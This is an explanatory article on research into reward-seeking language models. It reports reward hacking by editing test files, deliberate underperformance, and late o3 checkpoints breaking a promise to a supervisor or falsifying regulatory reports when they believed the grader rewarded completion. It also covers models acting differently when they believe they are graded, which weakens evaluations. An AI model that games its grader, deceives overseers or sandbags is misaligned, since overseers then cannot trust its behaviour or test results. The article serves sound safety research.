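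Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the late checkpoints favoured the grader over each of the three other authorities by a wider gap than the early checkpoints did. The gaps between those other authorities changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had responded more to any authority in the documents, those gaps should have changed too. In the linear model, this suggests that $g$ grew. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involves a promise, but mixed on two of the other main evaluations, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

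*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar trend in a simpler test. As capabilities training went on, the model relied more on hints about reward and less on direct instructions.

Choosing quotation marks to suit a grader is harmless. To test whether the same sensitivity affects a model's honesty, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about tasks that an agent can complete only by secretly breaking a rule. In one version, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other version swaps these preferences. In the test, the model needs a file-editing tool to finish a programming task, but to get access rights it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often the model made the promise and then broke it.

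| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at a rate close to 87 per cent before it read any of the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when documents led it to believe that the grader rewards honesty, even though those documents also said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. In a second test, where the model can avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

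These honesty tests set the grader only against OpenAI's leadership. They include no pairs without a grader, so the evidence that the change is specific to graders comes from the coding-style results.

### Checking the measurement on models with known tendencies

Redwood Research supplied two models that it had trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, with unit tests as the grader. Both had learned to reward-hack by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model favoured the grader's choice between comprehensions and loops, averaged over the three other authorities.

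| Model | Ordinary version | Version trained to reward-hack |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mention editing test files, so a model that had learned only to edit them should not have become more sensitive to a grader's preferences about loops. In gpt-oss-120b, at least, learning to hack one kind of grader seems to have come with a broader tendency to please graders. The much smaller change in Kimi K2.5 fits Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less deeply.

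Learning one exploit doesn't always make a model more likely to hack in general. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which draws on about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, found that the propensity to hack generalizes from one problem to another much more readily in gpt-oss models than in Qwen 3 models.

The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the method could tell them apart. It could on short Python tasks, but on the other three evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. They may be right, but they reached this explanation after seeing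 the result, and the training did at least move the model towards users.

### How much this says about ordinary models

Anthropic's experiment shows that a model can learn a general tendency to please its grader and extend it to biases it was never trained to exploit. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces this tendency, because the researchers gave the model both the beliefs about reward models and the training to act on them.

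The o3 evidence is closer to ordinary training, since it comes from a real production run of reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's customers never used these checkpoints, and safety training might have reduced the gap. Højmark and colleagues doubt that standard safety training would be enough. The 33-point gap on short Python tasks in the ordinary, publicly released gpt-oss-120b gives their view some support. They also acknowledge that their evidence of a rise comes from one run of one model.

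The preferences in the documents were artificial, and some were absurd. In one document, OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotation marks a commitment. A model might reasonably give little weight to such an order from its developer but readily believe that an automated grader checks for quotation marks, which could inflate the gap at any single checkpoint. Højmark and colleagues reply that differences between the documents cannot explain a change from one checkpoint to the next, because the documents were the same for every checkpoint. A later checkpoint could still absorb or recall them better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to remember them. The researchers examined these explanations and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

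Fine-tuning can also change more than the intended belief. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* acknowledges that its models were not broadly compared on unrelated prompts before and after fine-tuning. Training on documents might undo some of a released model's safety training, which would make later bad behaviour hard to interpret. This concern doesn't apply to the o3 checkpoints, which had no safety training to undo. The paper also describes an attempt to teach Kimi K2.5 that developers would make it unlearn its skills if it scored too highly on a test. The model sometimes concluded that this had already happened, and did badly on purpose because it believed it was no longer capable of doing well.

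A small gap is also hard to interpret, because models often failed to recall the documents while working on a task, although they could answer direct questions about them. A company that measured no gap in a new model wouldn't know whether the model had no tendency to please its grader or had just failed to recall the documents.

Outside criticism has focused on where reward-seeking occurs. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2026) distinguishes "reflexes", which stay the same whatever the evidence, from flexible reward-seeking, which changes with the evidence. He argues that most faults people see in everyday use are reflexes. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 keeps its verbal tics even after a user explains why they don't work and the model agrees.

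As nostalgebraist also points out, a model that looked for a grader to satisfy in every conversation would be nearly useless. METR, which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. Yet he uses that model almost daily and has not noticed it cheating. He suggests that models may pursue reward mainly on tasks that look likely to be graded.

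One of the paper's co-authors replied in the comments that this gives too much weight to one person's experience, and that people regularly see reward hacking in everyday programming. The critic answered that he was already convinced that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. They still disagree about how far the behaviour extends beyond tests and training. The paper's claim is narrower than their argument might suggest, since it treats reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. Another commenter proposed that the length of unsupervised work matters more than whether a task looks graded. The two usually go together, so everyday experience can't show which matters more, but an experiment that varied one at a time could.

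### Why a good evaluation score is weak evidence

Suppose OpenAI had tested the late o3 checkpoint for honesty, and the model believed the test rewarded honesty. Based on the promise experiment, it would have kept its word 91 per cent of the time in the test, but 13 per cent of the time on a job where it believed that only the finished task counted. The test result would be a very poor predictor of the model's behaviour on the job, even though it accurately measured behaviour in the test.

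A test is useful for telling two kinds of model apart only if they tend to get different results. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model is a reward-seeker. A model with the intended aims passes an honesty test 98 per cent of the time, and a reward-seeker that recognises the test passes 95 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is a reward-seeker is

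$$\frac{0.2\times0.95}{0.2\times0.95+0.8\times0.98}\approx0.195$$

which is almost where it started. If the reward-seeker did not recognise the test and passed only 40 per cent of the time, a pass would lower the chance to about 9 per cent. Running more tests of the recognisable kind would help very little.

A bad score can also mislead. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognise that it is in a safety evaluation but wrongly conclude that the evaluation rewards following every instruction. The model then complies with a dangerous request it would have refused if it had guessed the scoring correctly.

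Broader training, such as moving the coin around in CoinRun, may not work here. A reward-seeking model that predicts its grader well earns full marks on every new training task that the grader scores correctly, so adding these tasks does not penalise its reward-seeking. When developers train against a particular bad behaviour, the model may learn only that graders penalise it in that setting. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support from earlier work, in which training models not to scheme generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

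What a reward-seeking model does when it sees no grader also depends on why it seeks reward. Some models might value a grader's approval for its own sake, while others might seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding further training. The grader gap cannot distinguish these motives, because both make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* judges that current models mostly seem to value approval for its own sake. To check, it proposes changing what a model believes about the grader's power over its future, rather than what it believes the grader rewards, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Redwood Research thinks that even a model that values approval for its own sake is hard to predict in ordinary use, but that it might well keep acting as if it were in training.

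Developers can get better evidence from a high-quality grader that they keep out of training, like the stronger one in the rubric experiments. Redwood Research warns that this works only as long as developers don't train against its results. If they keep retraining until the model passes the held-out grader, the model may still be seeking reward in ways their tests no longer detect.
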